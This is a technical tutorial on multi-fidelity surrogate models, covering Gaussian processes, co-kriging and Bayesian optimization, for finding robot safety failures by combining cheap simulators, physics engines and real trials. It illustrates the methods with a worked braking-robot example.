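# Multi-fidelity surrogates for finding robot failures: combining cheap simulators, detailed physics and real trials

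## Searching for robot failures when each trial has a price

A multi-fidelity surrogate is a statistical model that learns from several sources of test results, such as a fast, crude simulator, a slower, more detailed one, and the physical robot. It predicts how the robot would perform in untested conditions and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. Engineers use it to decide what to test next and on which source, so that they find the conditions in which the robot violates a safety requirement before its users do. Each source is called a *level*, and levels differ in accuracy and in the time and money each test takes. The *top level* is the source whose results the search has to predict, ideally the robot itself.

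Multi-fidelity failure search builds on two older techniques. *Falsification*, which comes from control-system testing, deliberately searches for conditions that make a system violate a stated requirement. *Bayesian optimization* finds the lowest or highest value of a function when each evaluation takes a lot of time or money. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) traces its use in engineering design back to the 1960s. Both techniques work with a single level of fidelity, which is the simpler case to start with.

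### Why testers go looking for failures

Running a robot on ordinary work and recording what goes wrong takes too long when the robot mostly works, and each failure may harm people nearby. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, point out that safety testing often happens late in development, when the system is mature and failures can be extremely rare. Earlier real-world trials can be too dangerous. A Stanford thesis, *Approximate methods for validating autonomous systems in simulation*, is also based on the premise that failures are too rare for physical testing alone.

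Intuition is a poor guide to where a robot will fail. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma et al., 2025) describes a robot that learned pick-and-place tasks from more than 3,000 demonstrations with varied objects and positions. Changing the table height by a few centimetres cut its success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing closer than usual, which one might expect to matter more, made almost no difference.

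Testers therefore have to try many conditions, and on a real robot much of the burden is time. *From Rollout to Reset* (2026) reports that in earlier benchmarks a person sets up the scene before every run. In *ScaleEvals*, Sandhu, Sick and colleagues (2026) measured 14.8 runs an hour for manual testing of robot arms, with four hours of human work per 100 runs. The benchmark *RoboDojo* (2026), which has a standard reset procedure, is faster, with 180 runs across 18 tasks taking 202 minutes, a little over a minute each. *XPolicyLab* (2026), which uses that benchmark, still concludes that the cost of a physical trial now limits progress more than the cost of another simulator run.

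Automation helps here, but only partly. Sandhu and colleagues built a system that starts each run from the scene the last run left behind. It reached 23.0 runs an hour and cut the human work to five minutes per 100 runs. But a tester who wants a particular scenario, such as an object at the far edge of the table, can't rely on the previous run to leave it. Sandhu and colleagues present the system as a complement to tests that control the starting state.

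As a result, samples are small. Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, put the usual number at fewer than 15 trials per task. The figure in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) is 20 to 30, and in *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) it is 10 to 60. All three papers concern manipulation, where a failed trial is often just a dropped object. For a vehicle, a failed trial can be a collision, so the trials most useful to a failure search are also the most likely to damage the machine. The hourly rates above exclude both that damage and wear.

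### From a safety requirement to one number

A *scenario*, written x, is the list of settings that define a test, such as speed, floor friction and the position of an object. Running it at some level produces a record of the robot's states over time. The tester uses that record to compute a *safety margin*, a number that is positive if the robot met the requirement and negative if it violated it. For collision avoidance, a common choice is the distance at the closest approach. The falsification papers call the margin "robustness". The size of the margin is also useful, because clearing an obstacle by 5 cm rather than a metre suggests that a similar scenario might cause a failure.

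A *failure* is a scenario with a negative margin, and a careful tester states the fidelity level at which it occurred. Falsification is then a minimization problem in which the tester searches for the scenario x with the lowest margin and stops once a margin falls below zero. One failure proves that the system can fail at that level, but it doesn't show how often. Corso and colleagues treat estimating the probability of failure as a separate task, which needs a model of how likely each scenario is.

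Many requirements have several parts. *Verifying Controllers Against Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Optimization* (Ghosh, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) uses the standard rules for combining the parts' margins: "and" takes the minimum, "or" takes the maximum, and "not" flips the sign. Suppose a delivery robot must stop short of an obstacle and keep at least 0.3 m from a wall. If it stops 0.52 m short but passes the wall at 0.25 m, the margins are 0.52 and −0.05. The minimum is negative, so the run counts as a failure. The average would be positive, which would hide the failure.

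The "or" rule handles conditional requirements. Ghosh and colleagues give the example of a quadcopter that must stay below 3 m whenever its battery is under 30%. This is the same as requiring that the battery be above 30% or the altitude below 3 m, so the margin is the larger of (charge − 0.3) and (3 − altitude). At 20% charge and 3.5 m, these are −0.1 and −0.5, so the margin is −0.1, which reflects the battery shortfall but not the half metre of excess height. Which term sets the margin can therefore depend on the variables' scales. Corso and colleagues warn that variables with large magnitudes can dominate a combined margin. Dividing each variable by its range helps, provided the tester knows the range.

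### A robot that brakes for an obstacle

The following example is invented, but it is simple enough to check by hand. A wheeled robot sees an obstacle at 1.8 m and brakes. A scenario has two settings: the speed v, from 0.5 to 2.5 m/s, and the floor friction μ, from 0.2 (slippery) to 0.8 (grippy). The safety margin is the distance left to the obstacle at the point where the robot would come to rest, and it is negative if that point lies beyond the obstacle. A body that slows at a constant rate b covers v²/(2b) before it stops. The three levels differ in how they treat the braking:

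- The kinematic simulator assumes b = 4 m/s² on every floor, so its margin is 1.8 − v²/8.
- The physics simulator limits b to the smaller of 4 and 9.81·μ, because tyres can't brake harder than the floor allows. Its margin is 1.8 − v²/(2b).
- The real robot has the same limit and also reacts 0.2 s late, which costs a further 0.2·v. Its margin is 1.8 − v²/(2b) − 0.2·v.

| Scenario | Kinematic simulator | Physics simulator | Real robot |
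|---|---|---|---|
| v = 2.5 m/s, μ = 0.6 | 1.02 m | 1.02 m | 0.52 m |
| v = 2.5 m/s, μ = 0.2 | 1.02 m | 0.21 m | −0.29 m |

The real robot fails only on the slippery floor. The friction limit reduces the margin by 0.81 m and the delay reduces it by 0.5 m; neither alone would cause the failure. Neither simulator fails anywhere in the range, because both pass in their worst case, which is top speed on the slipperiest floor.

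The real failures fill roughly 0.4% of the range, in a corner where v is above about 2.3 m/s and μ is below about 0.25. A tester who drew speeds and frictions uniformly at random would need about 265 real trials on average to find a failure, or some 18 hours at the manual rate that Sandhu and colleagues measured. A sample of 30 trials would include at least one failure about one time in nine.

### A Gaussian process as the surrogate

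A search can do better than random draws only if it uses the margins from earlier runs. It does this through a *surrogate*, a statistical model that predicts the safety margin of scenarios not yet run and gives an uncertainty for each prediction. The surrogate is usually a *Gaussian process*, which treats the margins at any set of scenarios as jointly normal, with a correlation that falls as the scenarios become less alike. For example, runs at 2.4 and 2.5 m/s on the same floor should give nearly the same margin, while a run at 0.5 m/s carries little information about either.

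Before any trial, the model consists of a prior mean m₀ and a *kernel* k(x, x′), which gives the covariance between the margins at two scenarios. After n trials with margins y, Bayes' rule gives a normal distribution for the margin at any new scenario x:

mean: m(x) = m₀ + k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ (y − m₀)

variance: s²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ k(x)

Here k(x) lists the covariances between the new scenario and each scenario already tried, and K is the n × n matrix of covariances among the tried ones. After a single trial with observed margin y, if the tried and new scenarios have correlation ρ, the mean becomes m₀ + ρ(y − m₀) and the variance becomes the prior variance times (1 − ρ²). The prediction equals the observed margin with zero uncertainty when ρ is 1, and the mean and variance keep their prior values when ρ is 0. Repeating a scenario on a real robot rarely gives the same margin, so the model adds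 the noise variance to the diagonal of K.

The variance formula doesn't include the observed margins y. For a given kernel, the model's confidence at a scenario therefore depends only on where the trials were, even if their results were surprising.

Most of the kernel's settings must be estimated from the data. Liao and colleagues give each part of the scenario its own length scale, the distance over which correlation dies away, and choose the scales that make the observed results most probable. A long scale for friction would mean that friction hardly affects the result. This method can go wrong when there are few trials. Frazier notes that values chosen this way are sometimes unreasonable, and that a prior on the settings guards against this.

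### Fit, choose, run, refit

Bayesian optimization uses the surrogate to choose which scenario to test next. The tester first runs a few scenarios spread over the range and fits the Gaussian process to their margins. An *acquisition rule*, a formula computed from the model's predictions, then selects the next scenario. The tester runs it, refits the model with the new result, and repeats until the budget runs out or a margin is negative. The rule in Ghosh and colleagues selects the scenario with the lowest value of m(x) − c·s(x), where c sets the weight on uncertainty. A scenario can therefore be selected because its predicted margin is low or because the prediction is highly uncertain.

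As an example, suppose every trial uses the real braking robot, with friction fixed at 0.2 and a choice of five speeds. The margin has a prior mean of 1.0 m and a prior standard deviation of 0.8 m. The correlation between margins is 0.8 for speeds 0.5 m/s apart, 0.41 for speeds 1 m/s apart and 0.13 for speeds 1.5 m/s apart, and c is 2. The first trial, at 2.0 m/s, leaves a margin of 0.38 m. The table gives the predicted mean and the lower bound m − 2s, in metres, after one trial and after two.

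| Speed | Mean after trial 1 | Bound after trial 1 | Mean after trial 2 | Bound after trial 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.92 | −0.67 | 1.45 | 0.55 |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.75 | −0.71 | already run | already run |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.50 | −0.46 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| 2.0 m/s | already run | already run | already run | already run |
| 2.5 m/s | 0.50 | −0.46 | 0.37 | −0.53 |

After the first trial, the lowest bound is at 1.0 m/s, mostly because the model's uncertainty is high there. The second trial, at that speed, passes easily, with 1.35 m to spare. In the refitted model, the predicted margin varies with speed, the slow speeds look safe, and the lowest bound is at 2.5 m/s. The third trial, at 2.5 m/s, fails with a margin of −0.29 m. The model did not predict this failure (its mean there was 0.37 m), but its uncertainty was wide enough to put the lowest bound at that speed. Fixing the friction at its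 worst value made the search easy, and searching over both speed and friction would take more trials.

Ghosh and colleagues tested their version of the loop in simulation. In one case, similar to this one, a car has to stop before an obstacle while its sensor gives wrong distances at each of 100 time steps. With 250 runs, the loop found more failures than 250 random draws did, and its worst margin was on average about twice as far below zero (−0.0138 against −0.0067). This success is somewhat surprising because Frazier puts the method's usual limit at about 20 settings and a few hundred evaluations.

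Ghosh and colleagues also found that when a requirement has several parts, fitting one Gaussian process to each part and combining the predictions afterwards can work better than fitting a single process to the combined value. A Gaussian process with an ordinary kernel assumes that the margin varies smoothly, but a minimum or maximum has kinks where one part takes over from another. On a toy problem, the larger of two waves, the separate processes found the lowest point in about 5 steps in all 15 repeats. The single process took more than 35 steps, and in 5 of the 15 repeats it never found it. For one simulated controller, the single process found fewer failures than random draws. The braking robot's margin also has a kink, at μ ≈ 0.41. Friction has no effect on the margin above that value, but the margin drops quickly below it. Splitting the requirement into parts wouldn't remove this kink,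 because it comes from the physics.

Liao and colleagues ran the loop on real hardware, varying object position, table height and camera viewpoint over three tasks. They collected 2,331 real evaluations to check the predictions against. With a budget of 100 trials, the surrogate typically saved 20 to 40 of them compared with random testing, which still left operators 60 to 80 to run on the robot. The study used acquisition rules designed to map the robot's performance over the whole range, not to find its lowest value, so the result is stronger evidence that Gaussian processes can model real trials than of how fast they find failures.

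Larger savings would have to come from cheaper levels. Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2024) pose the same minimization with several simulators in *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems*. They use co-kriging, which fits one Gaussian process to all the levels, so that results from the cheap simulators inform predictions for the most accurate one. The braking robot suggests why this could work even when the cheap levels are wrong. The robot never fails in the physics simulator, but its simulated margin is lowest in the same corner where the real robot hits the obstacle.

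## What makes one simulator more faithful than another

*Fidelity* is how closely a level's results match the real robot's for a particular question. The physics simulator in the braking example is accurate enough to locate the robot's weak spot, but not to show that the robot fails there.

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the reality gap from the performance gap. The *reality gap* is the difference between the simulated and real environments, in how things move and what the sensors pick up. The *performance gap* is the difference between a controller's average scores in simulation and in reality. The performance gap can be small even when the reality gap is large, if the controller is robust to the simulator's errors.

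A failure search needs a narrower measure, the difference in safety margin at a single scenario. Leaving out the friction limit changes the braking robot's margin only on slippery floors, so an average over the whole range would hide most of that error.

### The parts of fidelity

A simulator advances time in steps, and longer steps require less computation per run. In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) simulated a car approaching a pedestrian crossing with steps of 0.5 s at low fidelity and 0.1 s at high fidelity. The longer step cuts a run from 50 steps to 10, but at its initial speed of 11.2 m/s the car moves 5.6 m between updates.

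The resulting error can make the margin too small or too large. For the braking robot at 2.5 m/s on the slipperiest floor, the physics simulator's formula gives a margin of 0.21 m. With half-second steps, a program that moves the robot before reducing its speed in each step gives −0.48 m, a failure, while one that reduces the speed first gives 0.77 m. With steps of 0.01 s, both programs come within about 1 cm of the formula, but they need 50 times as many steps per simulated second.

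The crude calculation's −0.48 m is also closer to the real robot's −0.29 m than the exact solution is. Keeping the old speed for a whole step has roughly the same effect as reacting half a step late, and the real robot happens to react 0.2 s late. The crude calculation is therefore more faithful for this question only by accident, and it would be less faithful than the exact solution if an engineer removed the robot's delay.

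Simulators also leave out some physics. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), which concerns robot hands, lists motor and gear effects that simulators often simplify or omit, including backlash (play between gear teeth), stiction (friction that holds a joint still until the force is large enough to free it) and delayed motor response. Omitting them saves computation, but the real fingers then exert different forces from the simulated ones. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that simulators also rarely model drops in battery voltage, which reduce the torque available for hard acceleration.

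Simplified contact models can cause failures that have nothing to do with the robot. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) examines a task with a can and a basket in PhysX, a widely used physics engine. At the start of each fault, PhysX reported that the two objects overlapped, by a median of 21.5 mm. In the cases traced in detail, the parts it reported as touching were actually about 15 mm apart, and the can had moved less than a millimetre in that step. PhysX then corrected the false overlap within one step, which threw the can. A scenario like this, which fails at a lower level but passes at the top level, is called a *false alarm*.

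Sensors and rendering take much of the computing time when simulating a camera-based system. In *SAVME*, Schlichting, Boord and colleagues (2023) simulated a car with a camera and a lidar (a laser scanner), and varied 16 settings that affect the simulation's accuracy and speed. They looked for faster settings that gave the same pass-or-fail result as the full ones. Under all three runtime limits they tried, the chosen settings had 2 updates a second instead of 10, no shadows, and a camera view of 66 to 286 m instead of 5,000 m. Runs took about a quarter of the usual time. These settings suit that car and its software. A robot that mistakes shadows for obstacles would need a simulator that includes them, and a robot without cameras wouldn't need rendering at all.

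The last part is the behaviour of other agents. Simulated people usually follow preset paths with a few basic reactions, according to Aljalbout and colleagues. A hospital delivery robot might pass every test against a pedestrian who walks straight ahead, then hit someone who hesitates and steps to the same side as the robot. With preset paths, testers don't have to model human decisions or ask volunteers to walk in front of a moving machine.

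### Whether simulators form a ladder

These parts can vary separately, so simulators are hard to rank until the tester has chosen which failure to look for. Suppose a robot clears glasses from a table, and the tester has one simulator with photorealistic images and crude contact physics and another with accurate contact physics and plain graphics. Only the photorealistic simulator can show the robot overlooking a glass because of glare, but the other is better for finding cases where a glass slips out of the gripper.

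Existing simulators have similar trade-offs. *ComFree-Sim* (2026) traces PhysX and Bullet to animation and games, where motion mainly has to look plausible, and contrasts them with MuJoCo and Drake, which were built for robotics and model contact more accurately. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) associates Isaac Sim, which runs on PhysX, with photorealistic rendering and sensor modelling, and MuJoCo with contact-rich manipulation.

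How faithfully a simulator reproduces physics can depend on the object. *GAUGE* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared three physics engines with motion-capture recordings of real objects on 14 kinds of task. No engine was accurate throughout, and the largest errors came with sudden impacts, fast-moving cloth and soft solids. The tests used measured physical properties but left the other settings at their defaults, so an engine tuned to one task might do better.

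### Models for sources without a ranking

A surrogate can combine simulators without ranking them. Poloczek, Wang and Frazier (2016), in *Multi-Information Source Optimization*, write the result of source ℓ at scenario x as

f(ℓ, x) = g(x) + δℓ(x)

where g is the true function, here the real robot's margin, and δℓ is the source's *discrepancy*, its systematic error. Each discrepancy has its own Gaussian process, so a simulator can be accurate on grippy floors and wrong on slippery ones. In the simpler version of the model, the discrepancies are independent, and the covariance between two results is

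cov[f(ℓ, x), f(m, x′)] = k₀(x, x′) + kℓ(x, x′) if ℓ = m, and k₀(x, x′) otherwise

Here k₀ is the kernel for the real margin, and kℓ is the kernel for the discrepancy of source ℓ. Results from different simulators are therefore related only through the real margin they approximate.

For example, suppose the real margin at one scenario has a prior standard deviation of 0.8 m, and two noise-free simulators each have a discrepancy with a standard deviation of 0.6 m. Running the first simulator once cuts the uncertainty about the real margin to 0.48 m, and running the second at the same scenario cuts it to 0.37 m. Many ranked models rule out that second gain because, as Poloczek and colleagues explain, they assume that a worse source adds nothing at a scenario where the tester has already run a better one.

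The gain to 0.37 m is real only if the two simulators' errors are independent. If both omit the same reaction delay and are otherwise accurate, they agree but are wrong by the same amount, and the model treats their agreement as evidence. Poloczek and colleagues address this with a second version of the model, in which sources in the same group have correlated discrepancies. For example, Isaac Gym and SAPIEN both use PhysX, so a tester has good reason to group them.

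*MISO-wiLDCosts* (2021) credits Lam and colleagues (2015) with the first method for unranked sources. That method fitted a separate Gaussian process to each source and then merged the predictions. Poloczek and colleagues instead use a single model, in which a run of any source updates the predictions for all of them.

The unranked approach isn't always better. Hossen, Javidian and colleagues (2026) note in *Multi-Objective Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization with Causal Priors* that ranked methods can pass errors up from lower levels, but they consider the choice specific to each application. A ranking is reasonable when two simulators differ only in their time step. It is harder to defend when they use different physics engines, although every extra discrepancy is another function to learn from real trials, and there may be fewer than 15 of those.

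### Noise, randomization and easier tasks

Some differences between test results, such as random noise, have nothing to do with fidelity. If repeated stops of the real braking robot vary with a standard deviation of 10 cm, averaging 25 of them reduces the uncertainty of the mean to 2 cm. But averaging the physics simulator's runs would not remove the 0.5 m error that its missing reaction delay causes at top speed. How a simulator models noise is still part of its fidelity, however. Aljalbout and colleagues note that many simulators add sensor noise of a fixed size, while a real depth camera's errors vary with distance and surface.

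*Domain randomization* means randomly varying a simulator's settings, usually in training, so that the controller learns to handle many conditions. Varying the friction simulates different floors, but if the simulator leaves out the robot's reaction delay, the robot will still react instantly on all of them. In a failure search, the tester also records the friction of each run so that the surrogate can learn its effect.

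A test that takes fewer resources may be a different task. For example, moving the obstacle from 1.8 m to 3 m makes a crash less likely and adds 1.2 m to every margin. If the tester labelled this a low-fidelity version of the original test, the surrogate would model the 1.2 m difference as simulator error.

### The lab robot as an approximation

Laboratory robots differ from deployed robots of the same model. Poloczek and colleagues list a closed test course for driverless cars among the cheaper approximations of a public road, and expect cars to behave significantly differently there than in the real world. Aljalbout and colleagues describe how wear and temperature change a robot over time, and note that experimenters often add safety mechanisms, such as virtual walls, that a deployed robot may not have.

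Small changes in a robot matter when it is close to failing. On a floor with μ = 0.26, the braking robot stops from 2.5 m/s with 7 cm to spare. If worn tyres lose a tenth of their grip, it fails by 6 cm. Over the whole range of speeds and floors, the same wear raises the share of failing scenarios from about 0.4% to about 0.9%. The lab robot is therefore, strictly speaking, one more source with its own discrepancy, and only results from deployed robots can show how large that discrepancy is. A tester without such results can still use the lab robot as the top level, but should state which machine was tested and in what condition.

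### Learned video models as a new cheap level

Since 2025, researchers have also tested robot controllers inside *video world models*, which are neural networks that generate the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's actions. The controller uses the generated images in place of real camera images to pick its next action, and the loop continues until a person or another model judges the video. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) found in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* that generated arm movements closely matched real video, but contact with objects remained difficult to generate realistically.

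Using a video generator as the simulator saves effort and money mainly in setting up scenes. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025) adapted the video generator Veo 2 to a two-armed robot. To test a new object or hazard, they edited a photograph of the scene instead of building a 3D model or buying a prop. They note that making a conventional simulator look like the real scene can take months of expert work.

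Errors in video models are harder to trace than errors in a physics engine. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* fed recorded positions back into PhysX and reproduced all 20 false contacts it had traced. Lowering the maximum speed at which the engine separates overlapping objects to 0.1 m/s stopped it from throwing the can. A video model usually has no such speed limit or friction coefficient to correct. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) names rules that physics engines enforce, such as conserving momentum and keeping solid objects from passing through each other. Of the 200 papers it reviews, only 34 make physical simulation a main contribution.

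A generated video can also look right while its numbers are wrong. Wang and colleagues tested six video models on rigid objects and found that the motion followed the expected type of equation but had incorrect accelerations. Few viewers would notice if a video showed the braking robot decelerating at 2.5 m/s² instead of 1.96 on the slipperiest floor, but the robot would then appear to pass by 5 cm when it really fails by 29 cm.

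Many of the errors favour success. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports that earlier models often showed a completed task after a failed grasp. A line fitted to their results implies a predicted success rate of almost 9% for a controller that always fails. In a failure search, such errors produce *missed failures*, scenarios that pass at a lower level and fail at the top level. The bias can also go the other way. The Gemini Robotics Team predicted success rates that were lower than the real ones.

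The judge can also make mistakes. In examples from *RoboWorld* (2026), a vision-language model gave scores of 4 or 5 out of 5 to videos in which almost nothing had moved. Even a correct score out of 5 gives a surrogate less information than a margin in metres.

Studies of these models mostly check whether they rank different controllers correctly. A failure search instead compares scenarios for one controller and deliberately targets unusual ones. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a model tuned on familiar controllers may misjudge a controller that reaches new states. In a test closer to what a failure search needs, the Gemini Robotics Team held one controller fixed and correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would hurt its performance more than new backgrounds or distracting items.

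It therefore makes more sense to treat a video model as an unranked source than to rank it above or below a physics engine. Its errors come largely from its training data, so they may differ from the engine's, which would make the two useful together. But the two may also share some errors. *ProWorld* (2026) adds failures generated in a physics simulator to the training data so that its model shows failed grasps more faithfully, and any contact errors in that simulator could carry over into the videos.

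## Linking the levels in one statistical model

The braking robot's two simulators can be ranked by fidelity, because the physics simulator is the kinematic one with a friction limit added. When a tester can rank the levels, the standard surrogate is co-kriging. *Kriging*, an older name for Gaussian process prediction, is named after D. G. Krige, who wrote about valuing South African mines in 1951. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2000), in *Predicting the Output from a Complex Computer Code*, applied the idea to computer codes that run at different levels of sophistication, using two versions of an oil reservoir simulator as their example. Forrester, in *Black-box calibration for complex systems simulation*, uses Gaussian processes to correct simple computer models with sparse data from physical experiments.

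### One equation for two levels

Let L(x) be the safety margin of scenario x at the lower level and H(x) its margin at the higher level. Co-kriging links them by

H(x) = a·L(x) + d(x)

The *scale factor* a is a single number. The *gap* d(x) is the higher level's margin minus the scaled lower level's margin, and it varies with the scenario. L and d are independent Gaussian processes, with kernels kL and kd.

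The covariance between any two results follows from multiplying out this equation. Because L and d are independent, every term that mixes them is zero, which leaves

cov[L(x), L(x′)] = kL(x, x′)

cov[H(x), L(x′)] = a·kL(x, x′)

cov[H(x), H(x′)] = a²·kL(x, x′) + kd(x, x′)

These formulas give the entries of one covariance matrix for all the runs. With 200 simulator runs and 10 robot trials, the matrix is 210 by 210. Prediction uses the same mean and variance formulas as an ordinary Gaussian process, with this larger matrix in place of K.

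The unranked model of Poloczek and colleagues starts with the real margin and adds an error term to get each simulator's margin. This error is independent of the real margin, whereas the gap in co-kriging is independent of the simulator's margin. With one simulator and one scenario, the two models can give the same answer. The earlier example, with standard deviations of 0.8 m for the real margin and 0.6 m for the discrepancy, matches co-kriging with a = 0.64 and a gap with a standard deviation of 0.48 m.

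### A floor under the uncertainty

Suppose that a = 0.9, the variance of L is 1 m² and the variance of d is 0.19 m². The variance of H is then 0.9² × 1 + 0.19 = 1 m², and the two levels have a correlation of 0.9 at any one scenario. If the simulator has no noise, running it once at x gives L(x) exactly. The only uncertainty left in H(x) comes from the gap d(x), which has a standard deviation of √0.19 ≈ 0.44 m.

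More simulator runs cannot lower that figure, because they carry no information about d. For example, if the model predicts a real margin of 0.5 m at x, the chance that the real robot fails there is about 13%, and a thousand more simulator runs would not change it.

A real trial does lower the uncertainty, even at a different scenario. Suppose the tester runs both the simulator and the robot at a neighbouring scenario x′, and that both L and d have a correlation of 0.8 between x and x′. Subtracting 0.9 times the simulated margin from the real one gives the gap at x′. Knowing this gap reduces the variance of the gap at x from 0.19 to 0.19 × (1 − 0.8²) = 0.068. The table compares the options, assuming noise-free results.

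| Runs so far | Standard deviation of the real margin at x |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 m |
| Robot at x′ | 0.60 m |
| Simulator at x | 0.44 m |
| Simulator at x and at any number of other scenarios | 0.44 m |
| Simulator at x and x′, robot at x′ | 0.26 m |

With more than two levels, the same equation links each level to the next one up, and the gaps accumulate. If both steps from the kinematic simulator to the real robot had a = 0.9 and a gap variance of 0.19, knowing the kinematic simulator perfectly would still leave 0.19 + 0.81 × 0.19 = 0.34 of the real robot's variance unexplained.

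### Fitting the scale factor and the gap

The tester has to estimate a and the size of the gap from the runs. *Bayesian analysis of hierarchical multi-fidelity codes* (Le Gratiet, 2011) uses regression to fit a line that predicts the higher level's margin from the lower level's, based on scenarios with results from both. The slope of the fitted line is a, its intercept is the average gap, and the scatter around the line gives the gap's variance. A separate maximum-likelihood step chooses the gap's length scales.

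For example, suppose the tester has run the braking robot and the physics simulator at the same four scenarios.

| Scenario | Physics simulator | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| v = 0.5 m/s, μ = 0.6 | 1.77 m | 1.67 m |
| v = 1.5 m/s, μ = 0.6 | 1.52 m | 1.22 m |
| v = 2.5 m/s, μ = 0.6 | 1.02 m | 0.52 m |
| v = 1.5 m/s, μ = 0.2 | 1.23 m | 0.93 m |

If the gaps at these scenarios are uncorrelated, Le Gratiet's formula reduces to ordinary least squares. It gives a slope of 1.46, an average gap of −0.94 m and a scatter of about 7 cm. At top speed on the slipperiest floor, the simulator's margin is 0.21 m, so the fitted line predicts a real margin of about −0.64 m. The real robot does fail there, as predicted, although none of the four scenarios used for the fit fails at either level.

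However, the predicted size of the failure is wrong. The true margin is −0.29 m. In this example the true scale factor is 1 and the gap is −0.2·v, the distance the robot covers during its reaction delay. That distance is largest at high speed, where the simulated margin also tends to be low. The gap therefore isn't independent of L, although the model assumes it is, and the slope has absorbed part of the gap.

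The error of 34 cm is almost five times the fitted scatter. Much of this overconfidence comes from treating the slope and intercept as exact when they were estimated from only four points. Including their uncertainty raises the standard deviation of the prediction from 7 to 17 cm, which makes the error about two standard deviations. Co-kriging with this extra term is called *universal co-kriging*.

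The regression needs scenarios with results from both levels because comparing different scenarios mixes the effect of the scenario with the effect of the level. Suppose the robot stops from 2.5 m/s with 0.52 m to spare, and the only simulator run on that floor is at 2.0 m/s, with 1.30 m to spare. Of the 0.78 m difference, 0.28 m comes from the speed and 0.50 m from the reaction delay, but we can't work out that split from these two results alone. The model can fill in the missing simulator result with a prediction, but any error in that prediction affects the estimates of a and d.

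Testers therefore often use a *nested design*, in which every scenario they run at one level also has a run at each lower level. *Kriging-based sequential design strategies using fast cross-validation techniques* (2012) describes nesting as unnecessary for building the model but useful for estimating its parameters efficiently. Shahrooei and colleagues start their searches with nested runs. For a robot tester, nesting adds one simulator run per real trial, which is usually negligible.

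### Fitting one level at a time

Nesting also makes the large covariance matrix unnecessary. In the recursive method of Le Gratiet (2012), in *Recursive co-kriging model for Design of Computer experiments*, the tester first fits a Gaussian process to the lower level. A second Gaussian process then models the gap, using the values of H − a·L at the scenarios with both results. The prediction for the higher level combines the two:

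mean of H(x) = a × mean of L(x) + mean of d(x)

variance of H(x) = a² × variance of L(x) + variance of d(x)

Le Gratiet proved that these predictions are identical to those of Kennedy and O'Hagan's model. The recursive version needs less computation because the time to invert a matrix grows roughly with the cube of its size. For three levels with 100 runs each, inverting three small matrices takes about a ninth of the time needed to invert one large matrix. For 500 simulator runs and 20 robot trials, the recursive version takes only about 11% less time, because the simulator runs account for most of the matrix size in both versions.

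The split in the variance is probably more useful to a robot tester. More simulator runs can reduce the first term, but only trials at the higher level can reduce the second. *Kriging-based sequential design strategies using fast cross-validation techniques* uses each level's running time and share of the error to choose where to run next.

Le Gratiet tested the method on a simulation of turbulent gas mixing with two settings. A run took 15 seconds on a coarse mesh and 8 minutes on a fine one. He fitted the model to 25 coarse and 5 fine runs, then checked it against 175 other fine runs. It explained 98.0% of the variation in one output, with a typical error of 0.038. A Gaussian process fitted to only the 5 fine runs explained 75.8%, with a typical error of 0.133. The 25 coarse runs together took less computing time than one more fine run would have.

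This is a favourable case, since both levels solve the same equations and the fitted scale factor was 0.92. The benefit also depends on fine runs being scarce. It shrank when Le Gratiet repeated the comparison with more of them, and with 25 the two models were equally accurate.

The same study shows how easily a tester can overestimate a surrogate's accuracy. A common check, *leave-one-out cross-validation*, removes one result at a time and predicts it from the rest. When Le Gratiet removed only the fine result, the estimated typical error was 0.0048, about an eighth of the true figure of 0.038. The coarse result for the same scenario was still in the data, which made the fine result much easier to predict than one for a new scenario. Removing both results gave an estimate of 0.10, which was too high but safer.

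### Where the assumptions break

The model assumes that a single scale factor, a, fits the whole range of scenarios, which is not true of the kinematic and physics simulators. They agree exactly when μ is above 0.41, so a should be 1 there. On the slipperiest floor, the physics simulator's stopping distance is 2.04 times as long as the kinematic simulator's, and its margin falls 2.04 times as fast as the speed rises. Any single value of a is therefore wrong for at least one of these floors, and the gap has to correct the error.

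Le Gratiet allows the scale factor to change with the scenario. For a second output of the gas simulation, he let it vary linearly with one setting, and the fitted value went from 1.42 at one end of the range to 0.94 at the other. He gives root-mean-square errors of 0.00726 with a constant factor and 0.00153 with a varying one. These are inconsistent with his largest errors of 0.23 and 0.16, because a single error of 0.23 among 175 test runs would produce a root-mean-square error of at least 0.017. If the figures are mean squared errors, the typical error fell from about 0.085 to 0.039, which is still a clear improvement. The varying factor adds another parameter to estimate from the same five fine runs.

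Standard co-kriging also assumes the gap is equally variable everywhere. With a = 1, the gap between the kinematic and physics simulators is zero over about 65% of the friction range, but it reaches −0.81 m on the slipperiest floor. Paired runs on grippy floors make the fitted gap variance too small for slippery floors, while a paired run on a slippery floor raises the uncertainty on floors where the simulators agree. If the tester chose five floors at random, all five would fall in the zero-gap region about one time in eight, and the model would then predict zero gap on every floor, with no uncertainty.

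The least obvious assumption is that once the tester knows L at x, results for L at other scenarios add nothing about H at x. It follows directly from the covariances. After the tester observes L(x), the remaining covariance between H(x) and L(x′) is

a·kL(x, x′) − a·kL(x, x)·kL(x, x′) / kL(x, x) = 0

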